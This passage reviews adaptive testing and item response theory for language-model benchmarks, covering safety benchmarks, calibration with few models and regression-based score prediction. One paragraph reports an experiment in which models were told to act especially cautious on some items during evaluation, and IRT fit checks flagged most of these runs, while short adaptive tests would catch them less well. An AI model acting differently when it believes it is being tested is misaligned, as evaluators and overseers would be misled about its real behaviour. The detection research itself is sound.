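Excluding calibration, the test used 2% of the items. Calibration required full runs of 17 models at four temperature settings, which control how random a model's answers are. Balkır and colleagues estimate that the method starts to save money only after about 70 further model evaluations on a dataset. Four of the five authors work or have worked for Trismik, an AI-testing company, so they may have an interest in the method's success. The team has published its code.

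### Safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues applied Hofmann and colleagues' Fluid Benchmarking method to six safety benchmarks. They calibrated the items on all but ten of the models, then compared each short test's ranking of those ten with the ranking by full safety score. This is a more independent check than measuring ability errors, as the ATLAS and medical studies did, because the reference is an ordinary score and not an IRT ability.

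The next table gives the Spearman correlation at the shortest test length where the adaptive test reached 0.90. It never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench. The fixed test contains the items that were jointly most informative about the calibration models, and the random items are scored by their plain average.

| Benchmark | Items | Length of short test | Adaptive | Fixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
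| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The largest reported reduction in test length is 99.9%, from 5,694 items to six on AIR-Bench. But 38 random items from the same benchmark, a 99.3% reduction, reached a correlation of 0.93. Most of the reduction is possible because AIR-Bench has far more items than are needed to rank ten models roughly. A correlation of 0.90 is also a modest target, since it typically leaves about six of the 45 pairs of models in the wrong order.

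Among these studies, adaptive selection failed most clearly on SafetyBench. Random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 questions, while the adaptive test was still at 0.82 after 3,000. The problem was the choice of items rather than the scoring formula, because random items scored by IRT also reached 0.97. Only 19 models were available to calibrate more than 11,000 questions, so many of the items that seemed most discriminating probably did so by chance.

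To reduce this problem, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a larger set of models and statistical priors that pull extreme discriminations back towards ordinary values. They separately calibrated eight benchmarks, which contain 5,067 usable items in total. For random samples as well as adaptive tests, they predicted the full score from the short result using a curve fitted to the calibration models.

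About ten adaptive items estimated scores on three of the benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. The paper describes this as a saving of 97% to 99% compared with running the benchmarks in full. But because random sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, about 15 to 23 random items would have done equally well. With 25 items, the adaptive test's advantage on these three benchmarks fell to between 4% and 21%. With 50, random samples matched or beat it on five of the eight benchmarks.

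The adaptive test's advantage lasted longer on a combined score for all eight benchmarks. With 25 items, its error was 22% lower than that of random selection, which needed about 55 items to match it. Beyond 100 items, the two were practically equal.

The same study also tried fixed 25-item tests, one for each of three broad tendencies it found in the models' abilities on the eight benchmarks. Their errors were 24%, 15% and 3% lower than those of random tests of the same length, though a 3% reduction hardly justifies the work of calibration.

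Besides shortening tests, IRT can help safety testers detect when a model is more cautious on some items than on others. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were under evaluation and should be especially cautious, either throughout the test or only on some items. They then checked the answers to 196 HarmBench items for patterns that were improbable at the model's estimated ability, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. The check caught at least 80% of the runs with selective caution, with a false-alarm rate of 10%, but was much less reliable when the model was equally cautious throughout. A short adaptive test would probably detect selective caution less well, because it mostly skips the very easy and very hard items that reveal these patterns.

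### Common results and differences

All five studies found that a few dozen items can give roughly the same result as hundreds or thousands. Where they compared tests of different lengths, adaptive selection usually had the largest advantage over random selection in the shortest tests. Balkır and colleagues also report that their method's lead shrank as tests got longer. Adaptive testing therefore suits a quick first check better than a final comparison of closely matched models.

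The two safety studies reached different results on HarmBench, the only benchmark they share. Spagliardi and colleagues found that adaptive selection had no advantage over random items at nine or 17 items, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a clear advantage at about ten. The first group calibrated on 67 models and evaluated rankings, while the second calibrated on roughly twice as many and evaluated the error in the score. They also used different selections of HarmBench items. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, so a result from one study may not hold in another study of the same benchmark.

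The value of the saving depends on the cost of each answer. Spagliardi and colleagues paid about $100 to run all 12,700 questions of SafetyBench and WMDP on 29 models, or less than $4 per model. Few testers would accept extra assumptions to save so little. By the medical study's estimate, a benchmark of 59,000 questions could cost about $1,475 per model, compared with less than $5 for an adaptive test. Saving that much could make frequent testing affordable, though a few hundred random questions would also cost a small fraction of the full price.

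## Comparison with random samples and fixed short tests

A fixed short test and a random sample with better analysis of the answers are both simpler alternatives to an adaptive test. Adaptive selection is worth the extra effort only if it gives better results than both with the same number of items.

### How fixed short tests choose their items

Most fixed short tests rely on redundancy between items, meaning that models that do well on one item often do well on certain others. Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023), in *Anchor Points*, measured this on six language-classification tasks. For every pair of items, they calculated the correlation between models' confidence in the right answer to one and their confidence in the right answer to the other. They clustered highly correlated items and kept the most central item of each cluster, called the anchor point. A model's score is an average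 of its results on the anchor points, weighted by cluster size, so an anchor point that represents 300 of 1,000 items counts for 30% of the score.

Vivek and colleagues used ten models to find clusters of items, then ranked 77 other models with tests of 1 to 30 items. Averaged over these lengths, Kendall's τ was 0.61 for anchor points and 0.53 for random items. The benefit levelled off as tests approached 100 items, and they acknowledge that large sets of anchor points can do worse than random sets of items. They recommend the method for quick checks during development, not as a replacement for large benchmarks.

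In 2024, Polo and colleagues used the same idea to build tinyBenchmarks. They clustered items by which earlier models had answered them correctly or by their IRT parameters, and kept the item nearest the centre of each cluster. With 100 of MMLU's 14,000 items and the gp-IRT formula, they estimated accuracy to within about 2 percentage points on average. For a model with 60% accuracy, the average error with 100 random items would be about 3.9 points, and matching tinyBenchmarks would take about 380 random items. Clustering by correctness became less reliable for models specialised in fields such as biology or finance, while clustering by IRT parameters was only slightly affected.

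A third fixed test, metabench, came out in 2025 and uses Fisher information to select items, as adaptive tests do. According to *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026), its developers fitted an IRT model, divided the range of abilities into as many bands as the test had items, and took the most informative item for each band. The items therefore cover all levels of ability, whereas an adaptive test concentrates on items near the ability of the model being tested. The developers then used a flexible regression to predict the full score from the answers. Metabench needs many earlier models for calibration and did poorly when Bowyer and colleagues calibrated it on 50 or fewer.

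### A random sample plus a regression

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 ways of estimating a model's full benchmark score from a few items. They used 19 benchmarks, which ranged in size from 277 items to 50,000 (ImageNet), and had full results for 83 to 448 models on each. They first treated a random three quarters of the models as already tested and estimated the scores of the rest, usually from 50 items per model.

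One of the simplest methods was also among the most accurate. It draws 50 items at random and uses the earlier models to fit a ridge regression that predicts the full score from the 50 answers. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, which limits overfitting when there are few models to learn from. The regression gives each item its own weight, much as discrimination weights the answers in the two-parameter model, but it doesn't need an ability scale or response curves.

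The next table gives the average error in percentage points when the new models resemble the earlier ones.

| Method | 50 items | 100 items | 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 4.8 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Random sample plus regression | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, plus regression | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Anchor points, weighted average | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| p-IRT | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
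| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

With 50 items, the regression reduced the error by an average of 37%. Searching through 10,000 random samples for the one that worked best on the earlier models only raised this to 42%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning to predict the full score matters much more than choosing the items. Hofmann and colleagues similarly found that, when testing checkpoints, most of the gain in rank prediction came from IRT scoring and less from adaptive selection. The regression is also far quicker to fit, taking 0.02 seconds on ImageNet compared with 29 minutes for gp-IRT.

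In Zhang and colleagues' own results, the regression had an average error of 2.9 points with 50 items, while a plain random sample of 100 items had an average error of 3.3. This contradicts their claim that a plain random sample beats every other method if it has twice as many items, even when the models are similar.

### Better items and a better regression

Bowyer and colleagues treat shortening a benchmark as a standard statistical problem, in which the items are the possible inputs to a regression and the tester has to choose a few of them. They choose items by a method called minimum redundancy maximum relevance, or mRMR. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first item is the one whose answers tell most about the models' full scores. After that, the program adds whichever item has the highest value of

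I(item; full score) / average I(item; items already chosen)

An item that reveals a lot about the full score still gets a low value if the chosen items already provide the same information.

Bowyer and colleagues predict the full score with kernel ridge regression, which can account for pairs of items as well as single items. In ordinary ridge regression, a right answer to a given item always adds the same amount to the prediction. In the quadratic version, which worked best for them, getting two items right can add more or less than the sum of the items' separate weights.

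The tests covered 13 benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers. On the seven from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 30 earlier models and a tenth of the items, the method's estimates differed from the full-benchmark score by 1.5 points on average, compared with 1.9 for gp-IRT and 2.8 for the plain average of a random sample. It put about 8% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 10% for gp-IRT and 12% for the random sample.

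Choosing the items well improved accuracy here. With the same kind of regression, the best of 10,000 random samples had an error of 1.9 points, and mRMR reduced this by about a sixth. However, replacing a plain average with a regression typically reduces the error more.

mRMR did not always perform best. With only 15 earlier models, it could not reliably identify the informative items, and gp-IRT, which picks a broad cross-section of the benchmark, had lower errors. When answers could be partly right, as in the document summaries scored by Balkır and colleagues, mRMR was not consistently better than the search through random samples. On programming tasks where a model gets several attempts, anchor points combined with regression did best on the longer tests.

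### When new models are better than earlier ones

Testers often evaluate a model because it may be better than its predecessors. Zhang and colleagues simulated this situation by treating the worst half of the models as the earlier ones and the best 30% as the new ones. The next table again shows average errors in percentage points.

| Method | 50 items | 100 items | 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
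| Random sample plus regression | 13.6 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, plus regression | 12.8 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| Anchor points, weighted average | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| p-IRT | 5.1 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| gp-IRT | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Corrected random sample (AIPW) | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

The regressions that had done so well were now off by 11 to 14 points, and adding items barely reduced the error. Fifty answers give a noisy estimate of a model's score, so a regression pulls its predictions towards the average of the models it was trained on. Suppose that average is 40% and the regression keeps 70% of any difference from it. A model with a true score of 45% gets a prediction of 43.5%, only 1.5 points too low, but one with a true score of 80% gets 68%, which is 12 points too low.

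Bowyer and colleagues found the same problem with their own method. When they fitted it to the worst half of the models and tested it on the best 30%, its average error rose from 1.5 points to 10.5, compared with 3.1 for a plain random sample. Fitting it to the worst 70%, which left no gap between the two groups, still gave an error of 7.6. The error hardly changed when, in a separate test, they held out whole families of models, such as Qwen or Llama. The regression therefore seems to fail more because the new models are stronger than because they come from an unfamiliar developer.

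This may also explain why tinyBenchmarks remained accurate when Polo and colleagues tested it on the newest models then available. Many new entries on a public leaderboard are no better than the old ones, so a split by date is an easier test than a split by score.

The last row of the table is a method that Zhang and colleagues adapted from statistics, called augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW). It starts with the average ȳ of a random sample of n items from a benchmark of N, then corrects for a sample that happens to be too easy or too hard:

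estimate = ȳ + (1 − n/N)(p̄_untested − p̄_tested)

Here p̄_tested and p̄_untested are the average predicted results on the tested and untested items. A ridge regression, fitted separately for each new model, predicts that model's answer to an item from earlier models' answers to it. Because the regression is fitted to the new model's own answers, it can adjust to a higher level of performance.

The formula is equivalent to ȳ plus the average prediction for the whole benchmark, minus the average prediction for the tested items. Suppose a model gets 60% of its sample right, and the predictions average 62% on the sample and 57% on the whole benchmark. The sample was apparently 5 points easier than the whole benchmark, so the estimate is 55%. Wu, Nair and Candès's factorised active querying uses the same kind of correction but also favours items with uncertain results when drawing the sample.

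AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks when the new models were stronger. The gains were modest, with an average reduction in error of 13% for 50 items and 2% for 200. With similar models, the reductions were 30% and 12%. The predictions can lower the variance of the estimate by at most a share of

ρ² / (1 + n/N)

where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual answers. A correlation of 0.5 would lower the variance by at most a quarter and the typical error by about 13%. Predictions are also worse for unusual models. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 items was more accurate on average than a plain sample of 100, but less accurate for models whose pattern of mistakes differed most from that of the earlier ones.

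### Why larger samples are hard to beat

When a sample makes up a large share of a benchmark, most of the answer is already known. The standard error of the average of n random items, as an estimate of accuracy on the whole benchmark, is

√(p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1))

The second factor reaches zero when the model has answered every item. The next table is for a benchmark of 1,000 items and a model with 80% accuracy. It compares the plain average with a hypothetical method whose error is always 30% smaller, which is about the reduction AIPW achieved with 50 items and similar models.

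| Items tested | Standard error, plain average (points) | Standard error, better method (points) | Random items needed to match the better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 97 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 338 |
| 500 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 671 |
| 800 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 891 |

With 50 items, the better method is as precise as a random sample almost twice as large. With 800 items, it matches a random sample only 11% larger, and the gain in precision is about 0.2 points.

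In practice the percentage advantage also shrinks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline in AIPW's advantage to the factor 1/(1 + n/N), but that factor is still 0.83 for 200 items out of 1,000, so it explains only part of the decline. Methods with a systematic error do worse, and an adaptive test also runs short of informative items.

### How far the criticism applies to adaptive tests

Zhang and colleagues and Bowyer and colleagues tested only non-adaptive methods. All of these, including the search through 10,000 samples, choose the items before the new model has answered any. Direct evidence on adaptive selection comes from other studies. Polo and colleagues tried an early adaptive version of tinyBenchmarks, which reduced the error on MMLU but took more than five minutes to run. Hofmann and colleagues found much less noise with adaptive tests than with tinyBenchmarks, while Balkır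 and colleagues found only a small advantage over a fixed test of equal cost.

The criticism does apply to any adaptive test that uses p-IRT to estimate a full score, since most of that score is predicted from earlier models' results. When the new models were stronger than the earlier ones and the set of items was fixed, p-IRT was less accurate than the plain average at every test length. Its errors were still much smaller than those of the regressions. An IRT model can place a new model above all the earlier ones and extrapolate along the response curves, whereas a regression has little basis for predicting scores outside the range it was fitted to.

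Adaptive selection could also keep a test from being too easy for a much stronger model. Bowyer and colleagues found that mRMR mostly picks items of medium difficulty for the fixed tests, and they warn that such a model may get all of them right. An adaptive program would switch to harder items, but the difficulty estimates it would rely on are least certain for items that few earlier models could answer.

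*BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, is a direct reply to Zhang, Dorner and Hardt. It estimates a model's full score by assuming that the model will perform similarly on items that earlier models answered similarly. The program repeatedly selects the item that should most reduce uncertainty about the full score, and stops when the estimate has settled and its 95% interval is narrow enough. To isolate the effect of item selection, the group also ran a version with the same statistical model but random items.

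Informed selection clearly beat random selection when almost every item had a different pattern of results across the earlier models, which happens when there are many earlier models or when scores are finer than right or wrong. It also helped when the new models were stronger than the earlier ones. When many items shared a pattern, informed selection could make the estimates worse, so the program selected items at random instead. With right-or-wrong scores and half of the available earlier models, it selected at random on three of six benchmarks when the new models were similar to the earlier ones and on four of six when they were stronger.

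This is evidence against the claim that item selection hardly matters, but it is weaker evidence for adapting to a model's answers. In the formula that Cordero Encinar and colleagues use, an item's value depends on which items the model has already taken. Whether the model got them right matters only through two settings that the program re-estimates during the test. Two models with very different abilities could therefore receive much the same items, so a well-chosen fixed test might also provide most of the benefit.

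Corrected random samples have been found to bring only modest gains, but factorised active querying saved far more items when it had complete records for earlier models. It also uses the answers to decide which items to favour, without the bias of a standard adaptive test.

Defenders can also point out that many tests are run on models that are not stronger than every earlier model. Bowyer and colleagues mention checkpoints during training and experiments with models below the current best. Past results are a better guide in these cases, although this helps the regressions as much as it helps adaptive tests.

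Some of the benefit of adaptation may not require choosing items one at a time. Ling and colleagues describe methods that first give every model the same small set of items, then find earlier models with similar answers and use them to choose the remaining items. The new model can answer these all at once, much as in a two-stage exam.

Comparing an adaptive test with mRMR and kernel ridge regression, using the same earlier models and the same number of items, would settle most of this. Bowyer and colleagues left out adaptive methods, and the studies of adaptive tests mostly compared them with random samples or with fixed tests like those that mRMR has since outperformed. An advantage over tinyBenchmarks therefore does not show that adaptation is needed, because a better fixed test might have the same advantage.

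## Whether item difficulty can be calibrated on AI models

An adaptive test chooses items well only if their estimated difficulties and discriminations are roughly right for the model it is testing. Testing agencies estimate these properties from the answers of thousands of people. AI researchers usually have many more items and far fewer models to answer them, and many of those models are variants of one another.

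### Many items and few models

The US military had roughly 2,700 answers to each item, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had 102. Each answer tells as much about the item's difficulty as about the model's ability, so the standard error of a difficulty estimate is roughly

1/√(Σ a²P(1 − P))

where the sum runs over the calibration models. The next table assumes a = 1, abilities that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and perfect knowledge of those abilities and of a. Real errors are therefore larger.

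| Calibration models | Standard error, item of difficulty 0 | Standard error, item of difficulty 3 | Chance that no model solves the harder item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.64 | 1.18 | 42% |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 12% |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.41 | under 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.13 | almost none |
| 2,700 | 0.04 | 0.08 | almost none |

When difficulty is calibrated on 12 models, an item that the tested model seems to have a 50% chance of getting right could easily be one that it gets right 35% or 65% of the time. The estimates are worse for hard items, which most models fail, and those are the items needed to test a strong new model.

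The table also treats each model as separate evidence. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) calibrated MMLU on 1,000 entries from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Only 869 of them were distinct models, and these came from just 50 combinations of model family and size. Item difficulties calibrated separately on two random halves of 500 entries each correlated at 0.99. A large leaderboard therefore gives reproducible difficulties, but both halves contained much the same families, so the agreement is little evidence that the difficulties would hold for a family missing from both.

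### Which estimation methods hold up

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied the problem by simulating 18,000 conditions. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks, generated artificial response matrices under three common IRT models, and checked how well four estimation methods recovered the values they had put in.

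Two of the four methods are classical. Marginal maximum likelihood finds the item parameters that make the response matrix most probable, averaging over an assumed distribution of abilities. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of parameters and summarises them. The other two handle large datasets better. Variational inference replaces the exact calculation with a simpler approximation, and the fourth method trains a neural network, an approach that *Lost in Benchmarks?* introduced for language-model benchmarks.

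The classical methods could become too slow or demanding to run on large benchmarks. The scalable methods could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a normal distribution. Real leaderboards often have few models, and these tend to fall into weak and strong clusters.

According to Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, Jiang and colleagues found that 30 test takers are too few to recover item parameters well. They advise researchers to simulate from their own fitted model. To do this, a researcher uses the fitted parameters to generate artificial answers from the same number of test takers, fits the model to those answers and measures how far the new parameter estimates are from the original ones. This check requires only computing time, but it cannot show whether the IRT model itself is wrong, because the artificial answers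 are generated from that model.

Bulut followed this advice for coding agents, which are language models working inside a program that gives them tools and instructions. The simulated leaderboards had roughly 27 or 54 runs on 200 or 500 tasks, and every task had the same discrimination, as in the Rasch model. Estimated and true difficulties correlated at 0.96. Because the true difficulties had a standard deviation of 1.5, this correlation still implies a typical error of about 0.4, roughly as expected from the table above. Results from a few dozen models can therefore separate easy tasks from hard ones, but cannot determine each task's difficulty precisely.

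Discrimination is harder to estimate. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tried to fit a two-parameter model to the results of 15 models, although it cites 200 or more as the usual minimum. The fit had not converged after two million evaluations, and the ability estimates ranged from −15.9 to 11.1. The ranking of the models still correlated at 0.986 with the reference ranking. Checking only the ranking of models that took every item can therefore miss a bad calibration. An adaptive test would have used these meaningless item parameters to choose its items.

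Limits and priors keep parameter estimates within a reasonable range but do not make them accurate. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) fits a two-parameter model to part of Humanity's Last Exam. Some discrimination estimates reached the imposed maximum of 5.00, while the median was 1.49. At its best ability level, an item at the maximum appears to carry 11 times as much information as a median item, so an adaptive program would pick it first. However, the data are not sufficient to determine whether the item's true discrimination is 5 or 2.

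To measure how much of this apparent quality is real, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, found the 25 items that discriminated best in one half, and checked how well the same items discriminated in the other.

| Safety benchmark | Discrimination retained, no priors | Discrimination retained, with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

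An item that retains 28% of its discrimination retains only about 8% (0.28²) of its apparent maximum information. Priors raise this to about 46%, a large improvement for a simple change, but a test that stops at a target standard error would still stop much too early.

### One ability or several

A single ability can describe a model only if the same strengths decide success on every item. The eight safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied clearly fail this condition. One factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' abilities and fitted badly, while three explained 77%. The first factor is strictness in refusing requests. Models that did well on HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. The second is truthfulness, which was almost unrelated to strictness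 (correlation 0.01). The third concerns harm that depends on context.

An adaptive test that measures a single "safety" ability would have to treat answers to OR-Bench-Hard as either noise or evidence in the wrong direction. Calibrating each benchmark separately avoids this but requires several tests instead of one.

Within a single benchmark the departures are usually smaller. Paquin and Jain estimated one ability for MMLU's science and mathematics subjects and another for the rest, and the two correlated at 0.965. They conclude that one test for both is "inherently flawed", which seems too strong for such a high correlation. The difference between the two abilities does matter when choosing among the best models. About 22% of the 50 best models at science and mathematics were not among the 50 with the highest overall scores, though chance differences in the scores would account for some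 of that.

Other benchmarks measure abilities they were not meant to measure. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) analysed 1,000 simple deduction puzzles about which animal is afraid of which. The items fell into three groups that matched the correct answers almost perfectly. One group contained the puzzles whose answer is "sheep", another nearly all the "wolf" puzzles, and the third the "mouse" and "cat" puzzles. Models apparently differed in which animals they tended to name, as well as in how well they could reason. An IRT program given these answers would still report an ability and a standard error.

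Models from the same family can also share response patterns. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, examined more than 6,500 leaderboard entries on MMLU. On high-school government and politics, many models derived from Mistral got higher ability estimates than other models that assigned the same average probability to the correct answers. These Mistral-derived models were stronger on the items with high discrimination. If a single ability explained everything except random noise, such differences should not correlate with the models' ancestry.

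### How well the IRT model fits

Psychometricians check whether an IRT model reproduces the relations between items found in the real answers. A common measure of this fit is the root-mean-square error of approximation (RMSEA), where 0 is a perfect fit. By convention, values below 0.05 are good, values up to 0.08 acceptable, values up to 0.10 marginal and anything higher poor. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* reports the RMSEA for ATLAS and for two fixed short tests built with IRT, whose developers had not published fit statistics.

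| Benchmark | ATLAS | metabench | tinyBenchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0.057 | 0.052 | 364 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.069 | 0.139 | 371 |
| HellaSwag | 0.048 | 0.050 | 647 |
| GSM8K | 0.044 | 0.042 | 507 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.060 | 0.081 | 370 |

ATLAS's fit is acceptable or good on all five benchmarks. It is clearly better than metabench's on TruthfulQA and ARC, and about equal on the other three. The paper attributes the tinyBenchmarks figures to estimating up to 15 abilities from 395 models. But even a poorly fitting statistical model normally has an RMSEA below 1, so values in the hundreds suggest that the calculation failed. Those values don't measure how badly tinyBenchmarks fits, and its estimates of full MMLU scores were still good.

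The ATLAS figures are also limited because they are averages over separately calibrated blocks of items, and a statistic calculated within one block cannot detect near-duplicate items split across blocks. The figures also describe the filtered bank rather than the original benchmark, and the filter had removed the items most likely to fit badly.

A better fit does not guarantee a better choice of items either. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted one-, two- and three-parameter models to about 100 language models' answers on Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU. The three-parameter model fitted best in most cases. They then kept the half of the items that each IRT model rated most informative and used them to rank language models left out of the calibration. The rankings correlated with those from all the items at 0.83 for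 the two-parameter model and 0.69 for the three-parameter model, which did no better than random items (about 0.7). The reported correlation for the Rasch model is 1.00, which is hard to believe for about 33 items, but the pattern of simpler models doing better agrees with the other evidence that the discrimination parameter is the main weakness.

### The same item in another language or format

Item difficulties can also change with the test conditions. In psychometrics, an item shows differential item functioning when it is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. Dhar and colleagues looked for something similar between languages, using Global MMLU in seven languages and MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, in 11 languages. All the models they tested had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

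Most tests are harder for these models in Swahili than in English, but that alone would not distort a calibration, because it shifts the difficulty of all the items together. The researchers therefore first aligned the two scales using the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking was most stable across languages. Then they tested whether each remaining item had become harder or easier relative to those stable items.

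| Benchmark | Items with a significant shift from English | Range across languages | Average size of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 48.3% | 34% to 63% | 1.14 units |
| Global MMLU | 31.8% | 21% to 69% | 1.50 units |

With about 100 models, estimation error alone would produce an average shift of only about 0.25 units for an item of medium difficulty. Across both benchmarks, the shifts changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points on average, and by about 38 points for items with significant shifts. Swahili had the highest rate on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM.

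Discrimination transferred between languages even less well than difficulty. On a scale where 1 means all languages rank the items identically, agreement on MGSM was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination in the two-parameter model. Someone who translates an English item bank therefore has to recalibrate it, or at least check it item by item.

Smaller changes, such as how answers are scored, also matter. Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 models that appear on two leaderboards with the same MMLU questions. One leaderboard records the probability of the right option, and the other records whether the model's generated answer was right. Ability estimates from the second leaderboard tended to be higher. Most of the gap in average scores seems to come from this difference in scoring, because the gap shrank when they counted the most probable option as the model's answer. But individual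 models still shifted by different amounts, and some shifted in the opposite direction. An item bank calibrated with one prompt and scoring rule is safe to use only with that same prompt and rule.

### Later and stronger models

A calibration is most useful if it holds for models built after it was made. Many replays do not test this. In Bulut's replay, for example, ability estimates from 25 adaptively chosen software tasks correlated at 0.98 with estimates from all 500, but the task difficulties were estimated from the same runs that were being tested.

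*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* describes two stricter trials on ARC Challenge. In the first, the team left all 321 Mixtral models out of the calibration. Unlike most of the others, these models route each piece of text through only some of their parts. In the second, the team calibrated on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. The next table shows mean absolute errors at the strictest stopping rule.

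| Models tested | Ability error | Accuracy error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random tenth of all models | 0.084 | 3.2 |
| Mixtral family | 0.091 | 4.4 |
| Later models | 0.126 | 4.4 |

The paper concludes that the calibration transfers reasonably well, and the ability error for the unfamiliar family hardly rose. But the reference ability again depends on the same item parameters. Accuracy is a more independent check, and the accuracy error rose by more than a third. If the tests were as long as in the main ARC experiment, which used 89 items, the adaptive test was probably less accurate for new models than a plain average of 89 random items, which would have missed by at most 4.0 points on average.

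Splitting models by release date is also an easier test than splitting them into weak and strong, where the regressions of Zhang, Dorner and Hardt failed badly.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* provides some reassuring evidence, based on 122 models and 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Simple measures of difficulty and discrimination stayed relatively stable when each developer's models were left out in turn. However, many of the items had become very easy for models released after June 2024. These items may have kept their relative difficulty, but they no longer distinguish strong models from each other.

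### Items that no model has solved

If every calibration model fails two items, their columns in the response matrix are identical, so any method that uses only the matrix must give them the same difficulty, even if one is slightly too hard for the best model and the other is nearly impossible. Maximum likelihood pushes that difficulty towards infinity, while a prior keeps it finite. Under the assumptions of the first table, with 100 calibration models and a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, every unsolved item would get a difficulty of about 3.7, whether the true value was 4 or 10. An item with a wrong answer key may get the same value.

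In the 166 runs that Bulut analysed on SWE-bench Verified, 27 of the 500 software repair tasks were never solved. The study's two-parameter model leaves them out, as is common practice, so a new agent that solved 20 of them would get no credit. If the tester kept them at a difficulty of 3.7, the agent would get credit, but the size of its lead over older agents would depend on the prior. The program would also have no basis for choosing which of the 27 to give the agent.

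The plain average has a clear advantage here, because solving 20 more tasks out of 500 adds 4 percentage points to the score without any assumption about how hard those tasks were. The problem is also worst on difficult benchmarks, which testers care about most, because their builders deliberately choose items that current models fail.

### Difficulties from other evidence

One remedy is to predict an item's difficulty from its wording. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) uses the language model Llama-3-8B to turn each question into 4,096 numbers, and trains a linear formula to predict difficulty from them. The formula can then estimate the difficulty of questions that no model has answered. The predicted difficulties did almost as well as those from ordinary calibration on measures of model fit and of the quality of ability estimates, including on questions outside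 the formula's training data.

Paquin and Jain tried the same idea on MMLU with a smaller text model, and it explained only 13% of the variation in difficulty. An item's subject alone explained 14%, and the two together explained 16%. One answer from a single model of average ability would explain nearly 40%, given the spread of difficulties they found and a discrimination of 1. A stronger text model may do better. The two findings are also compatible, because errors in individual difficulties partly cancel when many items go into one ability estimate. An adaptive test benefits less from this because it uses few items and chooses them by their individual difficulties.

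Testers can also add new items to an old bank's scale without rerunning the old items. They give each new item to a reference panel of models whose abilities are already known, hold those abilities fixed, and find the difficulty that best explains the panel's answers. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) applies this when a model is too strong or too weak for the bank. A search program adds complications to simple requests until it finds items that the model passes about half the time, and the panel's answers then place these items on the old scale. This can extend a bank that is too easy, but some panel members must be able to solve the new items. If only the new model can solve them, the panel's answers give little more than a lower limit on their difficulty.

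The probability a model gives the right option carries more information than whether its answer was right, since models that give that option 0.51 and 0.99 would both be marked right. Takayama and Shimizu fit the two-parameter curve to probabilities and right-or-wrong answers together. In their simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 with right-or-wrong answers reduced the error in the item parameters slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. But when they started with 100 models that had probabilities and added a few with right-or-wrong answers, the errors at first grew, because the method gives noisy and precise answers equal weight.

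The gain depends on how steady the probabilities are, which was assumed in the simulation. Many commercial models do not provide probabilities, and when a model reasons at length before answering, its answer has no simple probability. The method therefore suits multiple-choice tests of open models better than the difficult, open-ended tasks on which strong models now differ.

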